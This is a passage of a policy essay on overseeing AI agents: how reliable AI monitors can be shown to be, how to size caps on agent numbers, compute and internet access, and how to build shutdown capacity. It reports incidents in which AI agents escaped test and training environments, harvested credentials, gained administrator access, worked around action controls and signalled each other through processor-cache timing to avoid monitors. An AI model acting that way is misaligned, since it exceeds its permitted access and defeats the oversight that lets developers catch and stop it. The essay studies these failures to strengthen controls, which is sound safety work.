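Developers deal with this by checking in stages. For example, a classifier that uses little compute might flag 5% of sessions, and an investigator that uses more might then clear 98% of those, which leaves the same 10,000 alerts. But the investigator also clears some sessions that it shouldn't, just as requiring two pressure sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary calls, and adding the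 second stage cut this to 0.4%. Misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7% for the artificial data thefts and from 6.6% to 17% for the real actions. If the second stage looked only at what the first had flagged, it threw out 95% of the false alarms, along with 4% of the data thefts and 11% of the real actions that the first stage had caught.

cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a policy paper, argues from the problem of scale that monitoring a model's chain of thought offers little practical protection, since finding an event in one session is not the same as raising a useful alarm across millions. The distinction is right but the conclusion goes too far. Severe alerts can be rare enough for people to handle. In the five months that SecurityBrief describes, no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. What that silence can't provide is a miss rate. Nobody knows whether those tens of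 millions of sessions contained no severe event or several that the monitor overlooked.

### Whether anyone can state a PFD

The tests of auto mode show how much a probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on whether the trials resemble real demands. The same product missed between 5.7% and 81% of dangerous actions, depending on who chose the actions. There is no agreed population of dangerous actions to sample from, and a developer can't wait for many real ones to occur.

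One option is to claim no more than the worst relevant result supports. A developer whose agents do routine server maintenance under vague instructions would use the 81% and get almost no credit. A developer worried about data theft might start from 5.7% and then allow for thefts that look nothing like the artificial ones. This method is crude, but its errors are likely to be on the safe side.

Statistics can't do much more, because of an asymmetry that Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). If a system has run for *n* hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it survives another *n* hours is about even. A simple form of the calculation puts the chance of surviving another *m* hours at:

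n / (n + m)

If a system has run without failure in testing, and testing is the only evidence, the chance that it will run ten times as long again without failure is one in eleven. Engineers can predict much further ahead for a conventional system if they understand its design well enough to be, say, 95% confident that it contains no dangerous fault. Using a method called conservative Bayesian inference, they can then take *n* hours without failure as support for a prediction of about 10*n* more. That prior confidence comes from knowing why the system works. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of a large neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that AI components qualify. Any reliability claim for a language model used as a monitor would have to rest entirely on testing.

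Unlike steam, a monitored agent can also respond to its monitor. In internal use, OpenAI found that a long-running model sometimes worked around the controls on its actions. Misses then no longer occur randomly at a fixed rate, because the agent may be hardest to catch in the sessions where it does something dangerous. Averages over ordinary sessions don't show whether this is happening. The usual remedy is to have a red team build the hardest attacks it can, and to use its success rate in place of the probability of failure on demand (PFD). This bounds the risk only from an agent no more skilful than the red team, so the test has to be repeated when the agent improves.

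A monitor may also share faults with the agent it checks. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, noted that Anthropic appeared to have built the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent in the stress test was also Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model graded the results, with some human checking. If all three models misidentified which servers belonged to production, the agent would make the mistake, the classifier would let it pass and the grader might mark the decision correct. Human reviewers are not fully independent either. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, point out that a reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and then tends to confirm the explanation.

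Using monitors of different kinds helps, but shared faults limit the gain, as they do with two channels in a plant. If two monitors each miss 10% of events and share 30% of their misses, both miss 0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)², or 3.5%, instead of the 1% expected if they failed independently. With AI monitors, nobody knows whether the shared fraction is 30% or 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the miss rates together naive for this reason. Some situations are hard to interpret, every component may fail on them together, and new ones seem to keep appearing as testing continues.

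The Hugging Face incident is still a good reason to want different kinds of monitor. The alarms on 27 June and 19 July came from the monitors that happened to be running, which were ordinary security tools. These tracked network connections and account activity, and did not depend on understanding a model's reasoning.

Finally, test results go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe how, when a developer replaces the model behind its agents, the agents' behaviour changes overnight while the monitor is still calibrated to the old model. Between replacements, protections weaken more gradually as staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything and review more code in the same number of hours. The same pressure for productivity drives all of these changes, so the protections weaken together. This pattern would be familiar to a plant engineer, but Carlucci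 and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that it occurs at any particular company.

Monitors can be retested at every release, but the number of trials required limits the reliability anyone can claim. Showing a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1 takes 29 trials without a miss, which a red team could manage for each new model. Showing a PFD below 0.001 takes nearly 3,000, and they would have to be different attacks, because a thousand rewordings of one attack amount to little more than one trial.

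A developer can therefore claim a large PFD, something like 0.1, if the claim specifies the kind of event and the model and rests on a test set that others can inspect. No current method supports a claim of 0.001 for an AI monitor. If the tests are missing or out of date, the monitor should get no credit.

### Grades, guards and unsafe commands

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They think that AI developers have adopted the term without enough of the method. They suggest industry standards for individual hazards, comparable to the safety integrity levels that car makers and others use, and see the levels that AI developers already set for themselves, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, as a possible starting point.

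AI developers' safety levels are less like safety integrity levels (SILs) than they look. Both call for stronger protection as the danger grows, but a SIL also limits how often that protection may fail. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs and expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI. A SIL 2 rating would be hard to justify for a monitor whose miss rate varies from 6% to 81% depending on the test.

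Bloomfield and Rushby would avoid relying on the number. In what they call a guarded architecture, a simpler component checks the AI system and overrides it if necessary. They distinguish guards without AI, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, from guards that depend on it. A guard without AI can keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can locate the drone. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to recognise pedestrians, which takes AI. A token budget resembles the drone's boundary, while a language model that judges another model's intentions resembles the car's guard.

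Nuclear plants have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that steps in when the plant drifts towards its limits, and a shutdown system that must work. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which is valuable because they are disruptive and expensive, but the safety argument rests on the shutdown system. An AI monitor is well suited to the role of the limitation system. It can prevent most of the incidents that would otherwise trigger the backstop, and no one has to prove how many it prevents because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

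A third school distrusts failure probabilities for software altogether. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no component breaks. The analyst lists every command that someone or something can give and asks how it could do harm. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies this to an AI company whose agent might leak secret code. For the command to shut the agent down, the four questions are:

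- What if nobody gives the command when the agent leaks code?
- What if someone gives it when there is no leak?
- What if it comes too late?
- What if the shutdown lasts for the wrong length of time?

Carlucci and colleagues use the same method and decline to estimate likelihoods. They argue that there is no accepted way to break a loss of control over AI into steps, no catastrophic case in the historical record and no mature measure of how inclined a model is to cause one, so any number would give a false impression of precision. They list an organisation's own decision procedure as one cause of a late stop, even when the controller has correctly recognised the need to act. They also found that the published safety frameworks name someone who can expand a model's deployment early, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it.

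STPA is the best of the three for finding what is missing. Asking what happens if nobody gives the stop command on an evaluation leads fairly directly to asking which monitor is watching the evaluation. However, STPA can't size the backstop. Someone still has to decide how many dangerous events to expect, and if they refuse to write down a number, they usually end up using one that nobody has examined.

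Assigning a safety integrity level (SIL) to the AI part of the monitor would be a mistake for now, because people would read the grade as permission to weaken the backstop. Grading the rest of the chain would be useful. The systems that log an agent's actions, page the staff and carry the stop command are conventional software and hardware, which a developer can easily test thousands of times. Grading them would also reveal which requests no stop command can reach.

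For the detector itself, a sensible ceiling on credit seems to be the factor of 10 that process engineers allow for equipment without a formal safety design, with less credit or none where the tests are worse. The credit should lower the estimate of how often the backstop has to act, but it should not be used to justify a weaker backstop. Suppose a developer expects five dangerous events a year and its monitor covers the work in which four of them arise. With a factor of 10, the monitor lets through an average of 0.4 of those four, so 1.4 events a year reach the backstop, including the one the monitor doesn't cover. Making the detector ten times better would lower this only to 1.04, while extending the existing monitor to the remaining work would lower it to 0.5.

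## Setting caps on compute and access for AI systems

If an AI monitor isn't reliable enough to justify a weaker backstop, a developer needs limits that still hold when an agent's misbehavior goes unnoticed. A cap can limit an agent's total resource use, its rate of use, what it can access, or when a new model may start certain work. Each type of cap bounds a different kind of harm, so a developer who sets only one leaves the other kinds unbounded.

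Developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second.

| What the cap restricts | Example | Harm it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, in training | FLOP used to train one model | How capable the model is likely to become | Better training methods, and whatever the finished model does |
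| Total, in use | Tokens per run | How long one agent can carry on | Damage early in the run, and other runs that take over |
| Rate | Agents running at once, or FLOP per second | How much can happen before someone responds | Harm that a single agent can do quickly |
| Reach | No internet access | Which systems an agent can damage | Damage inside the boundary, and holes in it |
| Timing | A wait before a new model helps with AI research | How fast one generation of models can improve the next | Harm from other uses, and faults that take longer than the wait to appear |

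### A token budget that ended a break-in

In January 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a capture-the-flag test, in which a model has to break into a practice machine. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the agent accidentally gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the task impossible. The agent tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error in the test software blocked the command. It then left the test environment, found a password for someone else's machine, gained administrator access and continued collecting credentials. It stopped when its token budget ran out.

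The budget was the only protection that worked in this incident, and no monitor helped stop it. Anthropic later used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts for incidents of this kind, but the search missed this one. Staff found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator.

It took effect late, though. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the sessions in which Anthropic's models escaped from tests lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A budget limits harm only if someone sets it for that purpose, and the natural starting point is how long legitimate work takes. If 99% of legitimate runs finished within three hours, a four-hour budget would interrupt at most 1% of them, and it would have ended even the shortest of those sessions before the halfway point. For an agent that reads and writes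 50 tokens a second, four hours is 720,000 tokens.

A budget for each run doesn't limit what a series of runs can do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident left messages for one another on a shared server, and an agent whose budget is about to run out could leave instructions for the next run in the same way. The developer has to clear shared storage between runs, or set a second budget for all the runs on a task.

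### Agents multiplied by hours

To cap the number of agents, the developer needs to know how much misbehaviour is tolerable and how long it could last. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. If *N* agents are running, the response time is *T* hours, and the developer can tolerate at most *E* agent-hours of misbehaviour in one event, then:

N × T ≤ E

The rule has the same form as the distance formula for light curtains, with the number of agents in place of the hand's speed. It assumes the worst case, in which every running agent joins in from the start.

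In a hypothetical case, a developer's red team finds that agents need about 20,000 agent-hours to break into a well-defended company. The developer divides this figure by ten for safety and sets *E* at 2,000. The cap then depends on who ends the event.

| How the event ends | Response time | Most agents allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags it and staff stop it on schedule | 1 hour | 2,000 |
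| The monitor flags it, but the stop is as slow as OpenAI's was on 20 September 2026 | 2.8 hours | About 710 |
| The monitor misses it and a daily review finds it | 24 hours | 83 |

The one-hour figure is the sum of OpenAI's two 30-minute targets. It is optimistic because OpenAI measures the alert time from when its monitoring surfaces the activity, which may be after it began. The targets also leave out the time a stop order takes to work. Adding 15 minutes for each of these delays brings the response to an hour and a half and lowers the cap to 1,333.

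To choose between the rows, the developer has to decide how far to trust the monitor. If the developer runs 2,000 agents and the monitor misses an event, the agents can misbehave for a full day and accumulate 48,000 agent-hours, which is 24 times the limit. With 710 agents, a miss would still allow about 17,000 agent-hours, which is also over the limit.

Suppose dangerous events occur ten times a year and the developer will tolerate one missed event per century. The monitor and the shutdown it triggers can then fail only once in a thousand demands, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001. A developer can claim a PFD of about 0.1 at best for an AI monitor, which would mean one missed event a year. If each missed event lasts 24 hours, a developer who runs 2,000 agents because it expects to respond within one hour is accepting 48,000 agent-hours of misbehaviour about once a year. If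 that is unacceptable, the cap should be 83 agents, which keeps a 24-hour miss within the 2,000 agent-hours that the one-hour response would have allowed.

### What happens when the assumptions change

If dangerous events happened once a year instead of ten times, a PFD of 0.01 would be enough. A PFD of 0.1 would be enough only if they happened once in ten years, which few developers could show for a new model.

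The cap of 83 is just as sensitive to its own inputs.

| Change to the invented case | New cap |
|---|---|
| Reviews every 8 hours | 250 |
| A run budget that ends every agent after 6 hours, with nothing carried over | 333 |
| Only one agent in five ever joins in | 416 |
| Three more hours to finish the review and stop the agents | 74 |
| Each agent starts four helpers that the counter ignores | 16 |
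| A tolerable exposure of 200 agent-hours | 8 |

The third row is hard to defend because copies of one model tend to respond in the same way to the same situation. A developer would need good evidence that most of them would not take part. Dividing the agents into separate groups stops them from recruiting each other, but an impossible task could still push every copy into the same behaviour independently.

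Basing the cap on the average delay would also be a mistake, because half of all misses would then exceed the limit. An event that starts at a random moment waits an average of 12 hours for a daily review, and a cap based on that delay would permit 166 agents.

The daily review may also miss events, as Anthropic's search of its transcripts did. If each review catches only half of the events it examines, one in four will get past two reviews and last up to three days. A cap sized for three days is 27 agents. The review should therefore use different methods from the monitor, such as comparing network records with the list of connections each task needs.

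*E* is the number with the least support. The calculation treats harm as proportional to agent-hours, which is reasonable for slow work such as searching for a weakness in a well-defended network, but wrong for harm that takes one lucky step. In the January incident, a single agent obtained administrator access to someone else's machine in at most 34 agent-hours, far below the 2,000 in the example. Preventing that takes a limit on what the agent can reach, because any useful cap on the number of agents would still allow one.

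### Training without the internet

OpenAI adopted such a limit in the autumn of 2026. According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), a model escaped a closed training environment on 20 September by exploiting a misconfigured domain name system (DNS), the service that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened the boundary and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explained that frontier models now train without live internet access and that most evaluations also run without it.

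Agents still have browsers and other tools, but they use them on an "offline world" of stored web pages. They may communicate only with authorised agents. The rule has no end date. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that it will last until better safeguards justify wider access, and that OpenAI hasn't described those safeguards. A company under commercial pressure will find it easier to relax a limit if it hasn't written down the conditions for doing so.

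The limit is also less absolute than its name suggests. OpenAI kept some outside connections for logging, metrics and authentication, because staff can't run or monitor experiments without them. It then set agents built on its most cyber-capable models to attack the environment. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents gained limited forms of internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services. They also escaped from virtual machines. In another test, agents on the same hardware exchanged messages by changing what was in a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long data took to load.

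OpenAI says its attackers found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit "while concealing their activity from our monitors". Some routes might have been usable if the monitors had missed the activity, so this result doesn't show that the boundary is a backstop that works without monitoring. A stricter test would switch the monitors off and count only the escapes that the boundary itself prevents.

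In August, OpenAI had already described a better design principle. Its network controls are meant to hold even if an attacker compromises one workload or supporting service, much as a reactor's shutdown margin assumes that one control rod is stuck. The September escape needed only one misconfiguration, which suggests that the controls didn't yet meet this standard everywhere. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since put blocks in two independent layers and restricted DNS queries to approved domains and record types, but that outside evaluators haven't verified all the fixes.

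The rule does not cover models that customers use, since many of them have to browse the web to be useful. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, sandboxes are the main protection during research, while internal deployment relies on alignment tests and close monitoring. A developer therefore needs a separate limit on the number of agents working outside the sandbox.

Restricting access can allow a higher compute cap. If agents have no route to outside systems, the developer can tolerate more hours of misbehaviour because the agents can damage less. Suppose the tolerable exposure rises from 2,000 to 50,000 agent-hours for offline work. With a daily review, the developer can then run 2,083 offline agents, about as many as it originally wanted, while the cap for agents with internet access stays at 83. The higher cap depends on the boundary around the offline agents, so the developer should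 lower it again when someone finds a hole.

### Fourteen days before a new model does research

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes speed limits among five principles for AI legislation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that repeat the process faster. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small version of the limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

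A wait between generations of models limits how many there can be in a year. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26, even if building a model took no time. The table gives the number of generations a year if work on each new model starts only when the wait for the previous one ends.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
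| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

At the slower pace, 14 days makes little difference, but its effect grows as development accelerates. That is a good property in a backstop, because the restriction is tightest when the danger is greatest. But 17 generations a year would still be far too many for people to examine properly. By this measure, 60 to 90 days looks much closer to a real limit, and 14 days is better seen as a trial of the procedure. Business Standard describes it as experimental.

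The actual slowdown will be smaller than the one in the table, because older models can keep doing research during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last, and someone has to decide which models advance the frontier.

The safety gained from the delay depends on what staff do during it. Two weeks is long enough for a red team to run the 29 different attacks needed to support a probability of failure on demand below 0.1 for the monitor on the new model, but too short to find a fault like the one in January, which took Anthropic seven months to notice. A developer could therefore require finished tests, as well as the set date, before ending the delay. The fixed minimum should remain so that a model that passes quickly still waits.

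Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The decision applied only to that model, so it doesn't limit later ones.

### Where the proposed national limits come from

Most laws that mention training compute use it to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Developers of models above these thresholds must assess risks, publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents, but neither law limits how much compute they may use for training.

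In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, proposed caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement later that year with a far lower training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

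Multiplying the number of parameters in a language model (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens in its training text, and then by six, gives an estimate of its training compute in FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, from 2023, has 70 billion parameters and learned from two trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, just below MIRI's cap. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest models of early 2025 at a few times 10²⁶, so Aguirre's cap was a little above the largest models when he proposed it.

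Both numbers seem to come from judging how far above or below existing models it is safe to set a cap. Unlike the exposure rule, neither starts from a tolerable amount of harm, because nobody knows how to calculate how much harm a model will do from its training FLOP. The thousandfold gap between the proposals reflects different judgements about how much safety margin to leave for that uncertainty. MIRI's cap leaves more room for error but would forbid training models that companies already sell. Aguirre's would have disrupted less, but it is safe only if models just beyond those of 2025 are not dangerous.

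At the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, hardware would need 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, to perform 10²⁷ operations. If the same limit applied to training, a developer could train at most about three models of the maximum size in a year, which is stricter than a 14-day wait.

A national cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would do very little for a developer worried about misbehaving agents. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second at 100 tokens a second. The cap would therefore leave room for five million such agents, compared with 83 in the invented case. National caps of this size are meant to limit how powerful AI systems become, so developers would still have to set their own limits on how many agents they run.

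### Hidden computers and slower chips

An international cap has to hold even if someone builds a secret data centre. The exposure rule also applies here, with chips in place of agents. The number of hidden chips, multiplied by their speed and by the time inspectors need to find them, must stay below the training cap.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would perform about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. If inspectors need a year to find a hidden site, 79 chips could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Reaching Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 79,000 chips, and their electricity use would make the site much harder to hide.

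MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster limit is the best-justified number in either proposal because it gives inspectors years to correct a mistake. However, the limit is needed because the training cap is low, and enforcing it means tracking equipment small enough to fit in a cupboard.

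Hardware throttling would move part of the enforcement into the chip. The chip might run slowly unless it holds a current licence, or it might exchange data quickly with only a fixed group of other chips, to prevent anyone from building a larger cluster. A chip that slows down when its licence expires is fail-safe, because losing contact with the licensing authority leads to less computation. But the owner physically holds the chip and may have years to look for a way around the restriction. A state that makes its own chips could leave the mechanism out.

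Throttling is also useful inside a company, as a step between doing nothing and stopping everything. Suppose 2,000 agents misbehave for half an hour before the monitor raises an alert. They have used 1,000 of the 2,000 tolerable agent-hours, and at full speed they would use the rest in another half hour. If the alert automatically slows every agent to a tenth of its speed, the remaining 1,000 will last five hours, which gives staff time to investigate properly. A false alarm then slows work for a few hours instead of ending the run, so people are less likely to bypass the system. This kind of throttle does nothing if the monitor misses the event, so it can't justify raising the cap of 83. A throttle that is always on could, because it doesn't depend on an alert.

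### How a fixed cap weakens with time

Training methods improve, so the same amount of computation produces a better model each year. Effective compute is the amount that older methods would have needed for the same result. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, a fixed cap permits nine times the effective compute after two years, so Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ would then allow a model that would originally have needed 9 × 10²⁷. The thousandfold difference between his cap and MIRI's equals a little over six years of such progress.

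To keep the effective limit constant, regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, from 10²⁷ to about 3.3 × 10²⁶ and then to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The right schedule is uncertain because Epoch's researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency could improve by a factor of about 3 to 28 over two years. The rate may also rise. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding concerns how well models complete tasks, not how efficiently developers train them, but it is a reason to distrust a schedule based on the years before 2024.

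MIRI's draft addresses the erosion of compute caps by letting a technical body change the thresholds and by restricting research into more efficient training. The restriction tackles the cause, but it would be the hardest part to verify because a better algorithm can start as a few lines on a whiteboard. A cap that is lowered automatically unless regulators vote to keep it at its current level seems more practical, because delay and disagreement would make the limit stricter instead of looser.

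A developer's own caps become too loose as models improve, too. If next year's agent does twice as much in an hour, 2,000 agent-hours of misbehaviour can do what 4,000 would have done before, and the cap should fall from 83 to 41. The developer has to repeat the red-team exercise that produced *E* for each new model. A boundary around a training environment also weakens as models get better at finding holes in it. OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep attacking its own boundary, and it now includes the results in the safety cases used to decide whether frontier training can go ahead.

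### Objections to caps

Critics of compute caps argue that compute is a poor proxy for danger. A small model trained on a large model's outputs can gain much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation, and a model can also become more capable by using more computation while it runs. This is a strong objection to relying on a training cap alone, but a weaker one to capping the number of agents or what they can access, because those caps limit how much can go wrong whatever the model's ability.

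Limiting an AI system's abilities directly would avoid using compute as a proxy for them. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that society set limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each threshold. Business Standard points out that nobody has agreed on how to measure how far a system exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI suggests using model evaluations and measures of how well people can monitor a model. Such a limit would depend on tests that can miss things, which is the weakness that caps are supposed to compensate for. Compute is a worse measure of danger than a good evaluation would be, but it is much easier to count.

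Some people doubt that a cap is any more trustworthy than a monitor, because counting can fail too. Within a company, the count is easy to test. If the cap is 83, an engineer can try to start an 84th agent three thousand times in a night. If the system refuses every attempt, that supports a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.001 for that route. Nobody can test an AI monitor as easily, because each trial needs a new kind of misbehaviour. The engineer still has to find every way of starting an agent, including helpers that other agents start, since a route that bypasses the counter will bypass it every time. The objection is much stronger for caps between countries, because governments may cheat deliberately and inspectors have no record from which to calculate how often they would miss a hidden site. The best response is to set the limits on undeclared chips low enough that a missed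 site would take years to matter.

Practical burden is the objection most likely to decide what companies do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams to wherever the centres are, such as Iowa. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer said in September that training draws on many different tools and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments.

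OpenAI blocked the agents' access but kept the connections its staff need, which avoided most of the drawbacks Adler described. This left a weaker boundary, because its red team found the vulnerabilities in those connections. Acting alone is also less of a concern now, because Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Companies outside such arrangements still gain from ignoring them, which is partly why both Anthropic and OpenAI want common rules.

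A developer whose cap allows 83 agents instead of 2,000 gives up 96% of the work the agents could do at once. Better monitoring won't recover that work until someone can demonstrate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) near 0.001, but more frequent independent reviews can. Reviews every four hours would permit 500 agents and hourly reviews 2,000, provided that the reviewers find what the monitor missed and can stop the agents within the same interval.

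## Building and testing enough shutdown capacity for AI systems

A limit of 2,000 agents is safe only if someone can stop all of them within the hour the calculation assumed. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI needed almost three hours to stop a single training run.

### Two and a half hours after the alert

An agent in the run reached an outside service that its environment should have blocked. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown never happened, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, for a total of about 2.8 hours. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* puts the alert at about 12 minutes and counts the two and a half hours from the alert, which would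 make the total 2.7 hours.

On the longer count, 89% of the time passed after a person had acknowledged the alert, so even an instant alert would have saved only 15 minutes. According to CIOL, OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion over whether the monitor should have ended the job automatically. An automatic stop can slow the manual stop meant to back it up, because someone who believes the software has already stopped a run has no reason to hurry.

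If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing a serious alert covered this run, as seems likely, the run should have ended about 45 minutes after the agent got out. But the limit relied on a person to track the time. An automatic timer would be more dependable. It would start when the alert fires and stop the run after 30 minutes unless someone had cleared the alert, even if staff were confused about who was responsible.

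An automatic stop also depends on how severely the monitor grades an event. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found similar incidents that the monitor had graded less severely than the company expected. Some assessments counted an attempt as a failure because the agent had not obtained the information it sought, even though its requests had reached outside services. A stop triggered only by the highest severity grade would not have ended those runs.

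OpenAI then stopped far more than one run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes an OpenAI staff member saying that all inference (running a trained model to produce output) for its most capable models would remain stopped until the company had hardened its systems further. OpenAI also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

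### Listing what has to stop

A command that stops a model's output may leave other parts of the dangerous work running. The designer should list everything that could keep running, much as a pressure-relief study lists every cause of overpressure.

| What could carry on | Why a stop command may miss it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Other copies and versions of the model | Different teams run them under different names | One command for the whole model family |
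| Queued and scheduled jobs | They have not started yet | Closing the queue as well as ending the runs |
| Programs the agent has started | They no longer need the model | Ending every process in the agent's environment |
| Passwords and access keys | They still work after the agent stops | Cancelling them at the service that issued them |
| Work on outside computers | Another company controls the machines | Closing the accounts and calling the provider |
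| Customers' agents | The customer's software decides what happens next | Refusing requests and alerting the customer |

In July, OpenAI missed one version of a model for six days, which is the kind of gap in the table's first row.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that stops research jobs by cutting off their supply of model output. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job sends an identifying number with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with a central service whether the job may continue, and refuses its requests once a person or monitor has ended the job. OpenAI put the check in the engine because there are only a few kinds of engine to maintain, while many teams write research code and change it constantly.

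This design doesn't need the job's cooperation, which is its great strength. But CIOL points out that the job may continue without the model. If an agent has already started an ordinary script that copies a database, the script will keep running, so someone also has to end the agent's processes and cancel its access keys.

Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate systems for taking down its public models. Stopping a task can also depend on the customer's software. When the misalignment monitor blocks a customer's request before the answer begins, OpenAI returns a distinct error code. Software that treats this code as an ordinary outage might send the task to another company's model, which would resume the work. Customers should therefore program their software to halt the whole task when it receives this code, and test that it does.

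### Stopping everything within the time limit

Copies of a model share faults, so a developer that discovers a serious fault may have to stop every copy at once. Most stops concern only one run, but a shutdown system sized for one run would be too small for this case.

If a member of staff needs two minutes to stop an agent by hand, ten people would need 6.7 hours to stop 2,000. Over that time, the agents waiting to be stopped would run for a total of about 6,700 agent-hours, more than three times the 2,000 agent-hours that the hypothetical developer can tolerate. Automated shutdown can also be too slow. If each agent holds six access keys, stopping all the agents completely means cancelling 12,000 keys. A service that accepts 20 cancellations a second would finish in ten minutes, but one that accepts a single cancellation a second would need three hours and 20 minutes. A test on one agent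 would not make this difference noticeable, because even the slower service would cancel six keys in six seconds.

OpenAI says Control Room prevents further output within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction. The table applies that figure to 2,000 agents, assuming that all of them misbehave from the start and that the alert comes after 15 minutes.

| How the run ends | Total time | Agent-hours of misbehaviour |
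|---|---|---|
| The alert stops it automatically | 15.6 minutes | 520 |
| A timer stops it 30 minutes after the alert | 45.6 minutes | 1,520 |
| Staff stop it as slowly as on 20 September | 168 minutes | 5,600 |

The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which lets the system reuse a recent answer instead of checking the central service every time. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero, which would save about 19 agent-hours in this example. Deciding in advance which alerts stop a run immediately could save more, because the half hour allowed for a decision uses 1,000 agent-hours.

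None of these times applies when the monitor misses the event. If a daily review is then the only way to find it, a stop that takes 35 seconds barely shortens the response, which still takes just over 24 hours, so the cap stays at 83 agents.

### Several ways to stop, with one missing

| Route | What it does | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Ends jobs and closes the queue | Programs started outside the scheduler |
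| Credentials | Cancels permission to use models, data and outside services | Work that needs no further permission |
| Network | Cuts the machines off from everything else | Computation inside the isolated machines |
| Power | Turns the machines off | Copies and programs at other sites |

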